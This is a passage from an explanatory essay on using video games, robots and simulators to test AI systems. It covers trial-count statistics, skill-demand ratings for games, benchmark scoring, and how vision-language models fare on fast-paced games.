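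$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\bigr]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84\times 0.49}{0.01} \approx 384$$

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates, 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. A slightly more careful formula gives 388, so about 390 trials will do.

One robot takes 19.5 hours to run 390 trials of three minutes each, including resets. A game running at 1,000 times normal speed takes about 70 seconds to run 390 trials of the same length.

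The same formula shows that robot tests of the usual size can miss large differences between policies. If one policy succeeds 50% of the time and each policy gets 25 trials, the other must succeed about 85% of the time for a researcher to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The gap must be about 26 points with 50 trials, and about 14 points with 180, the number each policy gets in RoboDojo's physical test. Barreiros and colleagues warn of a significant risk that many robotics papers are measuring statistical noise.

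Still, seven robots could test two systems this thoroughly, at 19.5 hours each, in less than six hours. That is short compared with the years of experience that OpenAI Five needed. So Togelius's experience with robots is a strong reason to train systems on games but a much weaker reason to test them on games, at least for a single task.

Measuring general intelligence takes many tasks, which further raises the cost of testing on robots. With 390 trials on each of 100 tasks, one system would need 1,950 robot-hours. Fewer trials per task would be enough if only the average mattered, but every new task would still need its own objects, starting scenes and scoring rules. The real-world tests in these studies have few fixed tasks: 8 for Barreiros and colleagues, 18 in RoboDojo and 20 in the part of RoboColosseum that uses predefined tasks. Game collections are much larger. *PuzzleJAX* (Earle,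 Todd and colleagues, 2025) offers more than 2,500 puzzle games that all use the same software. For a test of general ability, this inexpensive variety may well matter more than speed.

### When a large model plays

The 70-second figure holds only if the player can keep up with the game. A small neural network can, but a large language model may need many seconds for each decision.

Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *AI GAMESTORE*, tested seven vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, on 100 simplified versions of popular games. Each game paused after every second of play while the model chose its next actions. Two minutes of play took 120 calls to the model, and each model played every game three times, so a full test took

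$$100 \times 3 \times 120 = 36{,}000 \text{ calls per model.}$$

The models, which were from 2025, took 12 to 18 times as long as human players, or about 12 to 18 seconds per call. Other models may be faster, but they would have to be more than ten times faster just to play in real time. Speeding up the games would have saved almost no time, because the delay came from the models.

| Set-up | Time for 390 three-minute trials, one after another |
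|---|---|
| Robot, reset included | 19.5 hours |
| Game at 100 times normal speed | 12 minutes |
| Game at 1,000 times normal speed | 70 seconds |
| Game that pauses for a large model, at the speeds Ying and colleagues measured | 234 to 351 hours |

A large model also takes time to run when it controls a robot, as the three general-purpose AI agents in RoboColosseum presumably did, so the last row doesn't mean that robots are faster. Another advantage of the game is that hundreds of copies can run at once, up to the limit set by the model's provider.

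Paying for model calls also reduces the percentage of money that a game saves over a robot. If each call cost two cents (an assumption for illustration), the 36,000 calls would cost $720 and a single two-minute run $2.40. A robot operator paid $30 an hour costs $1.50 for a three-minute trial, so the model can cost more than the person who resets the scene. The model would cost about as much if it controlled a robot. A game therefore still saves the cost of the operator and the hardware, but it no longer makes the whole test hundreds of times cheaper.

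Human players can't be sped up either, so any benchmark that compares AI with people has to collect its human data in real time. Ying and colleagues had 106 people each play ten games for two minutes per game, about 35 hours of play in total.

### Games that researchers cannot speed up

Researchers also can't use the fastest methods with most commercial games. Publishers design these games to run at normal speed for human players, and rarely release the source code needed to change this. DeepMind worked with StarCraft's publisher, Blizzard, on an interface for AI systems, and OpenAI used one from Valve, which publishes Dota 2. Few researchers can expect such help. Ying and colleagues list copyright and the variety of systems that games run on among the obstacles to using the original games in a public benchmark, so they built their own versions.

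Rebuilding a game can also make it faster. Hobbyists have written thousands of small grid-based puzzle games in PuzzleScript, a free tool. Earle and colleagues rewrote its engine to use many processor cores or a graphics processor, and the games they timed ran 2 to 16 times faster. The rewrite took effort even though everything in these games happens on a grid. The method for graphics processors requires the size of every list and map to stay fixed while the program runs, so large, open-ended games are difficult to convert.

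The games that run fastest tend to be among the simplest. No version of Skyrim runs at 250,000 steps per second, for example, so researchers must often choose between a fast game and a complex one.

### Simulated robots

Togelius's comparison leaves out simulated robots, which are an alternative to video games. A robot simulator has much in common with a video game. It calculates how objects move and collide, draws what the robot's cameras would see and restarts instantly. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) describes a robotics contest, held at a 2026 conference, that ran entirely in such a simulator. Each entry controlled two simulated arms through 400 episodes of at most 40 seconds, a total of under four and a half hours of simulated time. The organisers published the exact starting positions in advance, so entrants could practise on the test itself.

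The Toyota studies ran most of their trials in simulation. Barreiros and colleagues ran more than 47,000 simulated trials alongside their 1,800 real ones, and Lin and colleagues ran 58,000 alongside 2,835. Simulated scores may not be able to replace real ones, though. Barreiros and colleagues tested three policies on three tasks both ways. They expected higher scores in simulation, where there is less uncertainty, but on two of the tasks every policy did better in reality. One policy had trained only on the task being tested, one on many tasks, and one on many tasks and then on the task being tested. The table gives their success rates on those two tasks. The last column counts a real trial as a failure if it ran past the simulator's time limit.

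| Task and policy | Simulated | Real | Real, with the simulator's time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kiwi to center of table, one task | 13.5% | 44% | 20% |
| Kiwi, many tasks | 2% | 20% | 4% |
| Kiwi, many tasks plus practice | 9% | 82% | 70% |
| Turn mug upright, one task | 37.5% | 84% | 46% |
| Mug, many tasks | 48.5% | 56% | 28% |
| Mug, many tasks plus practice | 46.5% | 88% | 50% |

Much of the gap came from the time limit, because the simulator cut off attempts that a human operator would have allowed to continue. But the time limit can't explain the difference between 9% and 70% for the policy that had practised the kiwi task. This policy often failed to move from its starting position in simulation, but hardly hesitated on the real robot. The simulator also ranked the policy with extra practice second on both tasks, while in reality it came first on both. Its simulated score was so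 close to the leader's, though, that chance could explain the order.

The table leaves out the third task, where the real scores were not consistently higher, and the Toyota team had not tried to make the simulation match the robots exactly. But other evidence supports the same conclusion. *XPolicyLab* (2026) reports that the rankings in RoboDojo's real-world test only partly match those in its simulator, and concludes that the cost of physical trials now limits progress more than the cost of simulated ones. *AutoEval* found its automated real-world tests more reliable than earlier tests in simulation.

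A newer kind of simulator, the learned world model, is a neural network trained on recordings. It takes recent camera images and the robot's next action, and predicts the next image. The policy responds to that image with another action, and the cycle repeats until the episode ends. Nobody has to program the physics of cloth or crumbs, but small errors can build up. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports that earlier world models let the robot's position drift or lost fine details during long episodes, while its new model stayed consistent for longer. Such errors can change a policy's score. If the model wrongly predicts that a slipping cup stays in the gripper, the policy gets credit for a success that would not have happened. In late 2025, a Google DeepMind team compared predictions from a world model based on its Veo video generator with more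 than 1,600 real trials, and reported that the model predicted well which policies would do better.

An imperfect simulator can still reduce the number of real trials needed. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* combines many simulated trials with a few real ones. One way to do this is to run real and simulated trials from the same starting scenes, then run many more simulated trials from other scenes. The extra trials show whether the shared scenes were unusually easy or hard, and the researcher uses this to correct the real average. At best, the number of real trials needed falls to a fraction 1 − ρ² of the original, where ρ is the correlation between the real and simulated results from the same scene. A correlation of 0.9 would reduce the 390 trials to about 75, but a correlation of 0.5 would reduce them only to about 290, which hardly justifies building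 a simulator.

The mismatch between simulation and reality matters a great deal for predicting how a robot will perform in a kitchen, but less for testing general intelligence. People accept Super Mario Bros. as a test even though it has no real-world counterpart for its scores to match. Simulated robot tasks can also test more than movement. In one of RoboDojo's simulated tasks, an object disappears along a conveyor belt, and the robot must remember it and later pick out a matching one.

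The high cost of real robots is a reason to test AI in software, but that software could be a simulated robot, which is about as easy to restart and copy as a game. Most current tasks for simulated robots consist of picking up, stacking, opening and pouring things, so the case for games depends on whether they require a wider range of skills.

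## How can one tell which skills a game demands?

Showing that video games exercise many skills requires evidence from individual games, because two video games can demand very different skills. In Pac-Man, the player steers through a maze while four ghosts chase them, and loses a life by turning a moment too late. In TIS-100, the player writes short programs for an imaginary 1980s computer and can take as long as they need. A system could be excellent at one and hopeless at the other.

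Researchers record a game's demands in a demand profile, which rates how much of each cognitive skill the game requires. Raters score each skill separately on a scale whose levels have written descriptions and examples, called anchors. Without anchors, "a lot of planning" might mean three moves to one rater and thirty to another.

### Rating the demands of a test question

The method comes from work on written test questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales, each running from 0 (not needed) to 5 or above, with three example questions for every level. Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover areas of knowledge. The last two cover how unusual a question is and how much of it there is, both of which make it harder without calling for more ability.

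One of their examples is the Sally-Anne test. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the test-taker has to say where Sally will look for it. The test might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning.

Zhou and colleagues had a language model rate 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks on the scales, which produced 289,944 ratings. They checked that the model's ratings agreed with people's. *Scales++* (2025) used GPT-4o's ratings of questions on 16 dimensions to choose small sets that make evaluation cheaper.

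Researchers also use the scales to measure AI systems. They run a system on the rated questions, plot how its success rate changes as the demand for each skill rises, and read off an ability level for that skill. Suppose a system has levels of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four skills, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. Researchers would predict that the system fails, because its level on the second skill is 2 and the question demands 4. Its surplus on the third skill doesn't make up for this.

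For 15 language models, the ratings predicted success on individual questions well, and better than the alternatives that Zhou and colleagues tried, especially on new benchmarks. This is the best evidence that the ratings measure something real. The ratings also showed that many benchmarks don't measure what their designers claimed, either because they lack questions at some levels of the skill or because they require other skills as well.

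The scale for quantity matters a lot for games. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get right than one, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. Similarly, if a Mario level has 20 easy jumps and a player makes each one 95% of the time, with independent errors, the player will complete all 20 only 36% of the time. The level is hard, but a rater should still rate its demand for coordination as low.

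### A hundred rebuilt games

In February 2026, Ying and colleagues applied this approach to games. They want to compare AI with people on a sample of all the games that people could invent and enjoy. They argue that people design games partly as practice for real activities, so the skills that games require should resemble the skills that life requires. This replaces Legg and Hutter's set of all computable environments with a set that reflects human interests. However, selecting for enjoyment may exclude tasks that people need to do but don't find fun, such as filling in a tax return, which takes reading, memory and planning.

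Their platform, AI GameStore, produces and uses games in four stages:

1. The researchers took the top 100 games in five App Store categories in 15 countries, which makes 7,500 entries, and added the top 500 independent games on Steam, a store for computer games. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash then judged which ones a person could reasonably play within a few minutes, without much specialist knowledge, and which ones a programmer could rebuild for a web browser with a numerical score. They kept 100.
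2. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a new version of each game from its description, and software tested it for bugs. One of the researchers then played it and typed in complaints for the model to fix, on average 4.7 times per game. The whole process took about half an hour per game.
3. Three of the researchers independently rated each game on seven skills, then settled their disagreements by discussion.
4. People and AI models played the games.

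The rebuilt games use only key presses, can pause at any moment, and get harder with each level. Players gave them average ratings of 52 out of 100 for fun and 59 for challenge.

The seven skills partly follow earlier lists, including that of Zhou and colleagues. Two additions especially suit games: spatial-temporal coordination (acting precisely and at the right time) and world-model learning (working out hidden rules by playing). The table gives some of the anchors.

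| Skill | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | Spotting a white square on black | Matching tiles in Candy Crush | Locating an enemy from a sliver of shadow |
| Coordination | Clicking a large, slow button | Flappy Bird, basic platform jumps | Professional-level racing simulations |
| Memory | Recalling which way a character was walking | Finding the way through a maze seen only in part | Using information from hours earlier |
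| Planning | Dodging a slow projectile | A medium-difficulty sudoku | Running an economy, a war and diplomacy at once |
| World-model learning | A basic maze with colored exits | Discovering an unusual way to open a door | Deducing the physical laws of the game's world |
| Physical reasoning | Knowing that walls are solid | Simple Angry Birds levels | Building and flying a rocket |
| Social reasoning | Noticing an enemy that walks back and forth | Seeing what someone is trying to do | Leading a negotiation among several parties |

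### Four familiar games

The next table applies these scales to chess, Super Mario Bros., the role-playing game Pokémon Red and the online game Among Us. In Pokémon Red, the player explores a region, collecting creatures and training them for battle. In Among Us, players do chores on a spaceship while one or more impostors secretly kill them. The group periodically discusses who is guilty and votes someone off the ship. The ratings are illustrative, and another rater could easily differ by a point. They assume a person who knows the basic rules and plays a whole game.

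| Skill | Chess | Super Mario Bros. | Pokémon Red | Among Us |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Coordination | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Memory | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Planning | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| World-model learning | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Physical reasoning | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Social reasoning | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Some ratings come directly from the anchors. High-level chess is the example for level 4 in planning, and an enemy that walks back and forth on a platform is the example for level 1 in social reasoning. Others take some judgment. Pokémon gets a 4 for memory because the player must keep track of items, unfinished errands and their team's condition over many hours. Among Us gets a 5 for social reasoning because an impostor must remember what several other players have each seen and now believe.

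Chess reaches level 3 on one skill, while the other games each reach it on three, which supports Togelius's view of chess. But Mario requires almost no memory and Pokémon no timing, and only Mario, Pokémon and Among Us together reach level 3 on every skill. Among Us has the highest social rating, but this has little to do with its being a video game. Werewolf, a parlor game that requires at most a few cards, would have nearly the same profile except for coordination.

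A game's profile also depends on how long people play. The first two minutes of Pokémon require remembering almost nothing, so a memory rating based only on them would be perhaps 1 instead of 4.

### What the hundred games demand

Two minutes is exactly how long each session in AI GameStore lasts, and the selection had already favored short games. The average ratings reflect this:

| Skill | All 100 games | The 10 public games |
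|---|---|---|
| Visual processing | 2.23 | 2.40 |
| Coordination | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Physical reasoning | 0.96 | 1.30 |
| Planning | 0.95 | 2.20 |
| World-model learning | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Social reasoning | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Memory | 0.20 | 0.60 |

An average of 0.50 for social reasoning could mean many games with slight demands or a few with heavy ones. The published standard deviation, 0.81, narrows this down. If the ratings x are whole numbers, the average and standard deviation of the 100 games give

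$$\sum x = 50, \qquad \sum x^2 = 90, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \sum x(x-1) = 40$$

A game rated 0 or 1 adds nothing to the last sum, and a game rated 3 adds 6, so at most six of the 100 games can have reached level 3. That is the first level at which a player has to work out what someone else wants or believes. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the gap and explain that the computer-controlled characters in most of the games are naive and don't adapt to the player's thinking.

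The same calculation for memory, with a standard deviation of 0.72, gives only 8 to 11 games that require any memory. So the collection covers a wide range of themes but mostly tests seeing and timing, with some planning and physics. This is partly because each game had to be one that a person can play within a few minutes. That requirement would exclude games like Skyrim and Civilization, which Togelius used to illustrate the richness of video games.

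Ying and colleagues made ten of the games public and kept the other 90 private so that developers can't train on them. The public games are also less typical than intended. They demand more than twice as much planning as the full set and three times as much memory.

### How the scoring works

About 11 of the 106 human players tried each game, and their median score is the human baseline. The games paused every second for the seven models, which could update a scratchpad (a text file for notes) during each pause.

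Games count points in different ways, so Ying and colleagues convert each result to a percentage of the human median and limit it to between 1 and 10,000:

$$s = \min\left(10{,}000,\; \max\left(1,\; 100 \times \frac{\text{model's score}}{\text{median human score}}\right)\right)$$

They then take the geometric mean of the 100 results, which means multiplying them all together and taking the hundredth root:

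$$G = (s_1 \times s_2 \times \cdots \times s_{100})^{1/100}$$

An ordinary average would give far too much weight to one very high score. A model that scored 10,000 in one game and almost nothing in the other 99 would average about 100, the same as a typical person, but its geometric mean would be 1.1.

The geometric mean has a problem of its own, which is that a single zero makes the whole product zero. The floor of 1 prevents this, but it also affects the result. Suppose a model makes no progress in 35 games, which therefore count as 1, and reaches 27% of the human median in the other 65. Then

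$$G = (1^{35} \times 27^{65})^{1/100} = 27^{0.65} \approx 8.5$$

The ordinary average would be about 18. With a floor of 0.1 the geometric mean would drop to 3.8, and with a floor of 10 it would rise to 19, although the model would have played the same. This makes G useful for comparing models but hard to interpret as a percentage of human ability.

Fixing failures also raises G more than improving successes does. If this model doubled its score in all 65 of its better games, G would rise from 8.5 to about 13. If it instead raised its score in each of the 35 failed games to 27, G would be 27.

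### The February results

The best model, GPT-5.2, scored 8.5, though an appendix gives its score as 8.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.9 to 11.3. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were close behind, and the differences among the top six models were small enough to be due to chance.

The actual results were close to the invented example above. In 30% to 40% of the games, every model scored less than 1% of the human median. In most of the rest, models scored between 10% and 30% of the median, often making some early progress and then stalling while people kept improving. Models beat the median person in a handful of games, mostly casual ones that required some visual processing and little else. In these games, a simple strategy carried out quickly earns a high score.

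Ying and colleagues then grouped the games by skill. Models did worst on games that require memory, planning or world-model learning, and their scores fell further as games demanded more planning or social reasoning. The models did about as badly on games rated 2 or below for coordination, so slow reactions don't explain the low scores.

The evidence for a weakness in memory is tentative because it comes from about ten games, and those games may have shared other difficulties, such as a partly visible map.

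Scores also fell sharply as games required more skills at once. Ying and colleagues take this to mean that a model must be able to combine skills as well as have each one. That may be true, but scores would fall even if combining skills were no trouble. If a model is good enough at each skill for 70% of games, and its weaknesses are independent, it will be good enough at all four skills for only 24% of games that require four. To find out whether combining skills is itself a problem, researchers would have to measure each skill separately and check whether models do worse on games that combine them than those results predict.

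### A newer model on the public games

By October, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a new harness had scored above the human median of 100 on the ten public games, measured by the same geometric mean (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *VISTA*). A harness is the software around a model that feeds it observations, keeps its notes, offers tools and carries out its actions. In February, GPT-5.2 had scored 6.7 on these games.

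The harness accounts for a good part of the gain, since the same model scored much lower with a minimal one. It saves every image the game produces, and the model can call up any earlier image or enlarge part of one. It also keeps two note files, one on how the game works and one on the current situation.

A score above 100 doesn't mean the model beat the typical person in every game. For example, a total failure, counted as 1, and a result at the upper limit of 10,000 have a geometric mean of 100. Han and colleagues also warn that the public games, which came out before the model, may have been in its training data. The 90 private games would be a better test. Even so, the February scores are clearly a poor guide to what AI can do now, and a future version of the benchmark will probably need longer and more demanding games.

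### When a machine plays differently

The ratings describe what a person needs to play well, and a machine may not need the same things. In its account of Game Arena, Google says that chess programs such as Stockfish rely on search, while language models rely on recognising patterns. Chess has the same demand profile whichever kind of program is playing. Super Mario Bros. rates 3 for coordination in the illustrative table, but the program that won the 2009 competition searched for a path using a copy of the game's physics. Its win therefore isn't evidence of human-like timing.

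The harness that Han and colleagues built also reduces the demand on memory. A maze seen only in part gets a 3 for memory because a person has to build up a map in their head, but a model that can retrieve every earlier image only has to know which ones to look at. In one puzzle, the model called up four images from the previous 22 turns and worked out the map from those. On the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3, adding the stored images and the tools for inspecting them raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 70 to 94 out of 100. The model still has to judge which images are relevant, but that is a different skill from the one the raters had in mind. Zhou and colleagues had expected something like this, since working memory and processing speed are informative about people but reveal little about AI systems.

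The skills a game demands also depend on its controls. Luo, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* that a language model that plays through ready-made commands gets different support than a system that uses a keyboard and mouse. If a single command makes a character walk to a tree and chop it down, the game no longer tests coordination. A chess program and a person at a board likewise face different tasks. A profile should therefore describe a game together with its controls and the player's tools.

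Raters can also underrate a demand. Adults so easily see which figure on the screen is their own that a rater may hardly count this as a demand, but a vision-language model can get it wrong and then fail at everything that follows. Its low score might look like poor planning. Ying and colleagues give the example of Angry Birds, in which the player launches birds at structures with a slingshot. A failure there could come from poor physical reasoning, misreading the image or clumsy aim, and one can't tell which from the score.

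One way to separate these causes is to change a single demand and keep the rest of the game the same. Ying and colleagues had two students propose new versions of 30 of the games, partly to show that this is possible. In one original game, a mouse collects cheese while a cat patrols a single platform. In the new version, the cat can chase the mouse anywhere but notices the mouse only when it is in view, so the player has to think about what the cat can see. Doing well in the original and badly in the new version would be fairly direct evidence that a model is weak at social reasoning or planning. The researchers did not test the models on these new versions.

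## How well do video games test perception and timing?

The AI GameStore games demand seeing and timing more than any other skills, and tabletop games hardly test either. To play from the screen, a person has to find the objects that matter, see which way they are moving, infer what the picture doesn't show, and press a button in time. In the Atari shooting game Assault, for example, an enemy projectile reaches the player about 0.2 seconds after it appears, according to *AtariBench* (Fu, Huo and colleagues, 2026).

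AI systems don't always face the same task as human players. Researchers may give a system a written description of the screen, which removes the test of visual perception, or pause the game while the system chooses a move, which removes the test of timing.

### From pixels to a button press

The Arcade Learning Environment, the Atari framework from 2012, shows an agent the console's 210-by-160-pixel picture and accepts 18 joystick actions (three horizontal positions, times three vertical ones, times fire or no fire). *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) presents the framework as a platform for "general, domain-independent agents", with hundreds of games designed to challenge people.

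DeepMind's 2015 network made the framework famous. An earlier version, in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), had already learned to play from raw pixels. The 2015 network gets from the picture to an action as follows:

1. It merges each frame with the one before, keeping the higher value of each pixel, because many Atari games drew some objects only in every other frame.
2. It converts the result to greyscale and shrinks it to 84 by 84 pixels.
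3. It stacks the four most recent images. One image shows where a ball is, but not where it is going.
4. Several layers of filters scan the stack, the first for simple patterns such as edges and the later ones for combinations of these.
5. The last layer outputs one number for each available action, which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes that action and plays well afterwards.
6. The agent takes the action with the highest number and holds it for four frames, so it makes 15 decisions per second.

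Nobody tells the network which pixels are the ball. It starts with useless estimates and corrects them by playing. If it takes action a in situation s, receives reward r and finds itself in situation s′, training moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'), \qquad \gamma = 0.99$$

In Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. Suppose the network estimates the value of moving left at 2.0. It moves left, scores nothing immediately, and estimates the value of the best next action at 2.5. The target is 0 + 0.99 × 2.5, or about 2.48, so training raises the first estimate a little. Over millions of such corrections, the value of hitting a brick spreads back to the paddle movements that made the hit possible.

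The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. At 15 decisions per second, a point scored about 4.6 seconds from now counts half as much as one scored immediately. This discounting suits games that need quick reactions better than games that need long-term planning.

### What the 2015 network achieved

DeepMind trained the same design from scratch on each of 49 games. It compared the results with those of a professional games tester, using a scale on which random play scores 0 and the tester scores 100:

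$$100 \times \frac{\text{network's score} - \text{random score}}{\text{tester's score} - \text{random score}}$$

The network scored above 75 in 29 of the games and about 1,300 in Breakout. It earned no points in Montezuma's Revenge, but this is weak evidence about its vision, because the player must make a long series of correct moves before the first reward. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning, a later system succeeded in 57 games in 2020.

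Each game required 38 days of play, or more than 900 hours, while the tester practised for about two hours. Togelius found this surprising for such simple games, since the changing state of a game fits into the console's 128 bytes (1,024 bits) of working memory. The picture, by comparison, has 33,600 pixels.

Atari games may not have required much vision, either. Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015), in *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the learned filters of DeepMind's network with a fixed list of simple features, such as which colors appear where and how far apart two patches of color are. A weighted sum of these features was competitive with the network. Learning visual features from scratch was still an achievement, but the games mostly showed a few colored shapes on a plain background.

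The Atari framework also never tested speed, because the game advances only when the agent sends an action. This hardly mattered in 2015, because a small network can choose an action within milliseconds, but it matters a great deal for a vision-language model that takes ten seconds.

### Vision-language models on games from the 1990s

*VideoGameBench* (Zhang, Griffiths and colleagues, 2025) has models play ten Game Boy and MS-DOS games, including Doom II, Kirby's Dream Land and three secret games. A model gets the raw picture and a description of the goals and controls, and may keep written notes. It may not use maps drawn over the picture or any information from the game's memory. Software detects checkpoints by comparing the screen with images from recorded walkthroughs, and the score is how far into the walkthrough the last checkpoint the model reached comes.

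In VideoGameBench, the game keeps running while the model thinks. In a second version, VideoGameBench Lite, it pauses. The best models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 0.48% live and 1.6% paused. The paused score is higher only because it averages three games instead of ten. In both versions, both models reached just one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through Kirby's Dream Land, which averages to 0.48% over ten games and 1.6% over three.

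Zhang and colleagues also estimated by hand how far each model got between checkpoints. Averaging these estimates over the same three games gives a fairer comparison:

| Model | Live | Paused |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.22% | 1.99% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.02% | 2.07% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.03% | 2.15% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.07% | 1.07% |

Pausing the game helped GPT-4o somewhat and the others hardly at all, though each model played each game only once. Zhang and colleagues call the improvement considerable, but these numbers don't support that. The models of early 2025 were too slow, but even with unlimited time they didn't understand what was going on. In a Zelda game, they correctly identified the exit at the bottom of the screen, then kept pressing "down" even when their character wasn't above the door. In Doom II, Gemini 2.0 Flash used up its ammunition on an enemy that was already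 dead.

The interface was awkward but usable. The researchers reached the first checkpoint in both Kirby's Dream Land and Doom II themselves while seeing only the latest frame and waiting at least half a second between actions.

### Recognising objects and following motion

AtariBench uses simpler games to find out what goes wrong. Models play 20 fast Atari games for 30 seconds each. The benchmark leaves out board and card games because a model can play them from a still picture. Each game runs at ten actions per second and pauses while the model chooses its next one to ten actions. The model sees the current frame, its last three turns and up to three earlier turns that changed the score.

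Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 did best among the models Fu and colleagues ranked, though newer models have since replaced all of them. Small networks, each trained on a single game, were also available for 16 of the games and came first in 14 of them.

Fu and colleagues then asked the models multiple-choice questions about short sequences from ten of the games. Perception questions ask what is in a picture and where, such as how many yellow fish there are. Motion questions ask which way something is moving, and decision questions ask what to do next.

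| Model and reasoning setting | Perception | Motion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (on) | 85% | 47% | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (high) | 65% | 72% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (low) | 100% | 69% | 82% |
| GPT-5.4 (low) | 91% | 74% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (high) | 88% | 93% | 98% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised every object but often got its direction wrong, even though many of the questions offered only "left" or "right". The last row, for GPT-5.6 Sol, comes from a different part of the study, in which Fu and colleagues used that model to judge the other models' mistakes and gave it the same questions to check that it was competent. Its 93% on motion suggests that newer models have largely overcome this weakness, at least when answering questions, as the study did not have it play.

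The judge examined 300 randomly chosen turns by three models and found mistakes in 106 of them. Misjudged motion accounted for 41, poor decisions or control for 27, wrong positions for 19 and misidentified or overlooked objects for 15. Only one came from misunderstanding the rules. In one game of Breakout, the ball was moving down and to the left, but Gemini 3.1 Pro described it as moving down and to the right, then moved the paddle right five times.

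Past frames can also confuse a model. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road, GPT-5.4 described a blue car as still on the chicken's right after the car had passed to the left. Fu and colleagues retested 28 cases in which models had misjudged a position. The models still made an error in 11 cases when given the full history, but in only three when given just the current frame. A player still needs several frames to see motion, though. The 2015 network needed only four, which it received in a fixed order.

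### When the game doesn't wait

The relative importance of slowness and misunderstanding has changed in the newest models. *Gym-Anything-RT* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 100 small games that can run at any speed. In one, the player enters a code by clicking keys on a keyboard that keeps rotating. The table shows the share of games that Astra solved at its highest reasoning setting, and how much game time passes while a model takes ten seconds to respond, a delay that Aggarwal and Welleck describe as common.

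| Speed of the game | Game time lost in ten seconds | Games solved |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 10 s | 9% |
| 4 times slower | 2.5 s | 17% |
| 16 times slower | 0.6 s | 48% |
| 64 times slower | 0.16 s | 57% |
| Paused | None | 75% |

When a game runs 64 times slower, a ten-second response takes up about as much game time as a quick human reaction. At that speed, Astra solved 57% of the games, while a person playing at normal speed solved 45%. That person was one of the researchers and tried only 20 games, so that person's true rate could be anywhere from 26% to 66%. Even so, Astra seems to understand these games about as well as a person does, and to fail at normal speed mainly because it is slow. More reasoning barely helps while the game is running, because it takes more time. At its lowest reasoning setting, Astra solved 8% of the games at normal speed and 58% when they were paused.

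A slow model can also lose to a weaker but faster one. *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took 19 seconds per response, with Jev, a model built for quick choices, which took half a second. When the games paused for each response, GPT-6.1-sol did better in five of six types of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. When they kept running, it averaged 1.5 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.5. A paused benchmark may therefore not rank models correctly for live play.

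*Realtime-Bench* (Tang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with 27 people on 20 games and 30 web tasks, such as winning an auction before it closes. People succeeded in 72% of their attempts at the games, and the best agent in about 32%. On the web tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52% of the time and people only 7%, probably because people needed longer to read the instructions. A time limit therefore favors whoever is quicker at the part of the task that takes the most time, whether that is a person or an agent.

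### How a benchmark can remove the skill it claims to test

Pan and colleagues describe the current state of each game in text, so their benchmark tests timing without vision. Tang and colleagues provide screenshots, but they label everything the player can click so that trouble locating objects doesn't hold the models back. They also provide only one frame per second, which is too slow to follow a fast ball.

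Reading the game's memory is another shortcut. A program that reads the ball's position from the Atari's 128 bytes of memory doesn't have to find the ball on the screen. OpenAI Five received the state of Dota 2 as thousands of numbers through the game's programming interface, so its victory over the world champions didn't test vision.

Even a short text message can give a model information it would otherwise have to get from the screen. When a player loses the ball in Breakout, the screen shows no ball until the player serves a new one. AtariBench sends the model a message when it loses a life. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 2.3 points with these messages and 1.5 without them, because without them it sometimes failed to detect that it had to serve. The messages made no clear difference to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

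| Benchmark | What the model receives | Does the game wait? |
|---|---|---|
| VideoGameBench | Raw picture | No |
| VideoGameBench Lite | Raw picture | Yes |
| AtariBench | Raw picture, messages about points and lives | Yes |
| Gym-Anything-RT | Raw picture | Both versions |
| Realtime-Bench | Picture with labels | Both versions |
| *The World Won't Wait* | Text | Both versions |

Helping a model play does no harm if researchers also test it without that help. Hu and colleagues' lmgame-Bench lets researchers switch its perception, memory and reasoning aids on or off separately. If a model plays much better with a text description of the screen, its vision was limiting its play.

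### Is it fair to pause the game?

Researchers who pause games argue that pausing separates reasoning from speed. A model's speed depends partly on its provider's chips and on how many other people are using them, and a faster chip doesn't improve the model's understanding. Models did hardly any better on AI GameStore's slow-paced games than on its others, which gives this argument some support. But Ying and colleagues paused all the games, so the result can show only that the models had problems besides fine control. It can't show how they would have done if the games had kept running.

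Tang and colleagues tried a compromise that charges models for thinking but ignores the speed of the hardware. Their Token Clock advances the game according to how much text the model writes:

$$\Delta t = \frac{n}{64}$$

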